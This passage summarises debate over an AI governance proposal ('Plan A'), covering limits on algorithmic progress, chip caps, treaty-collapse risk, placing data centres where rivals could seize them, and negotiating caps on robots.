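The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that its model includes the progress that would happen anyway. Some of that progress is unavoidable because research on AI safety also produces better algorithms. The group thinks limits on publishing would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret.

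The opposite policy would be to dismantle the chip industry and let algorithms improve. One critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithms by more than a factor of two, but trusted governments to control factories and chips, which are physical objects. The group said this policy might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main concern was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would have a large advantage in a world that had given up its other chips.

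Tom Davidson has a related objection to the plan's growth. More chips make more AI labour available for ordinary work, but if the treaty collapsed, companies could immediately use those chips for AI research. The American cap for 2032 is 25 times the world's total at the start of 2029. Even if limited computing power would have prevented a software explosion in 2029, it might not prevent one with that many chips. The reviewer replied that safety depends more on what people know about controlling AI when an explosion begins than on how fast the explosion is.

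Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many chips is a good idea only if rapid growth brings large benefits, inspectors can check how companies use the chips, and governments can destroy them if the deal fails. To make destruction easier, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could quickly seize them. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such valuable and vulnerable sites could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them in a false alarm.

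Friedman also expects governments to bargain over exemptions and over which industries profit, and the caps on robots would be a likely subject. The reviewer points out that a cap per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on the number each country already has. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. If they left out automated cranes or self-driving lorries, companies would have a reason to move AI labour into construction and transport, where it would no longer need a permit.
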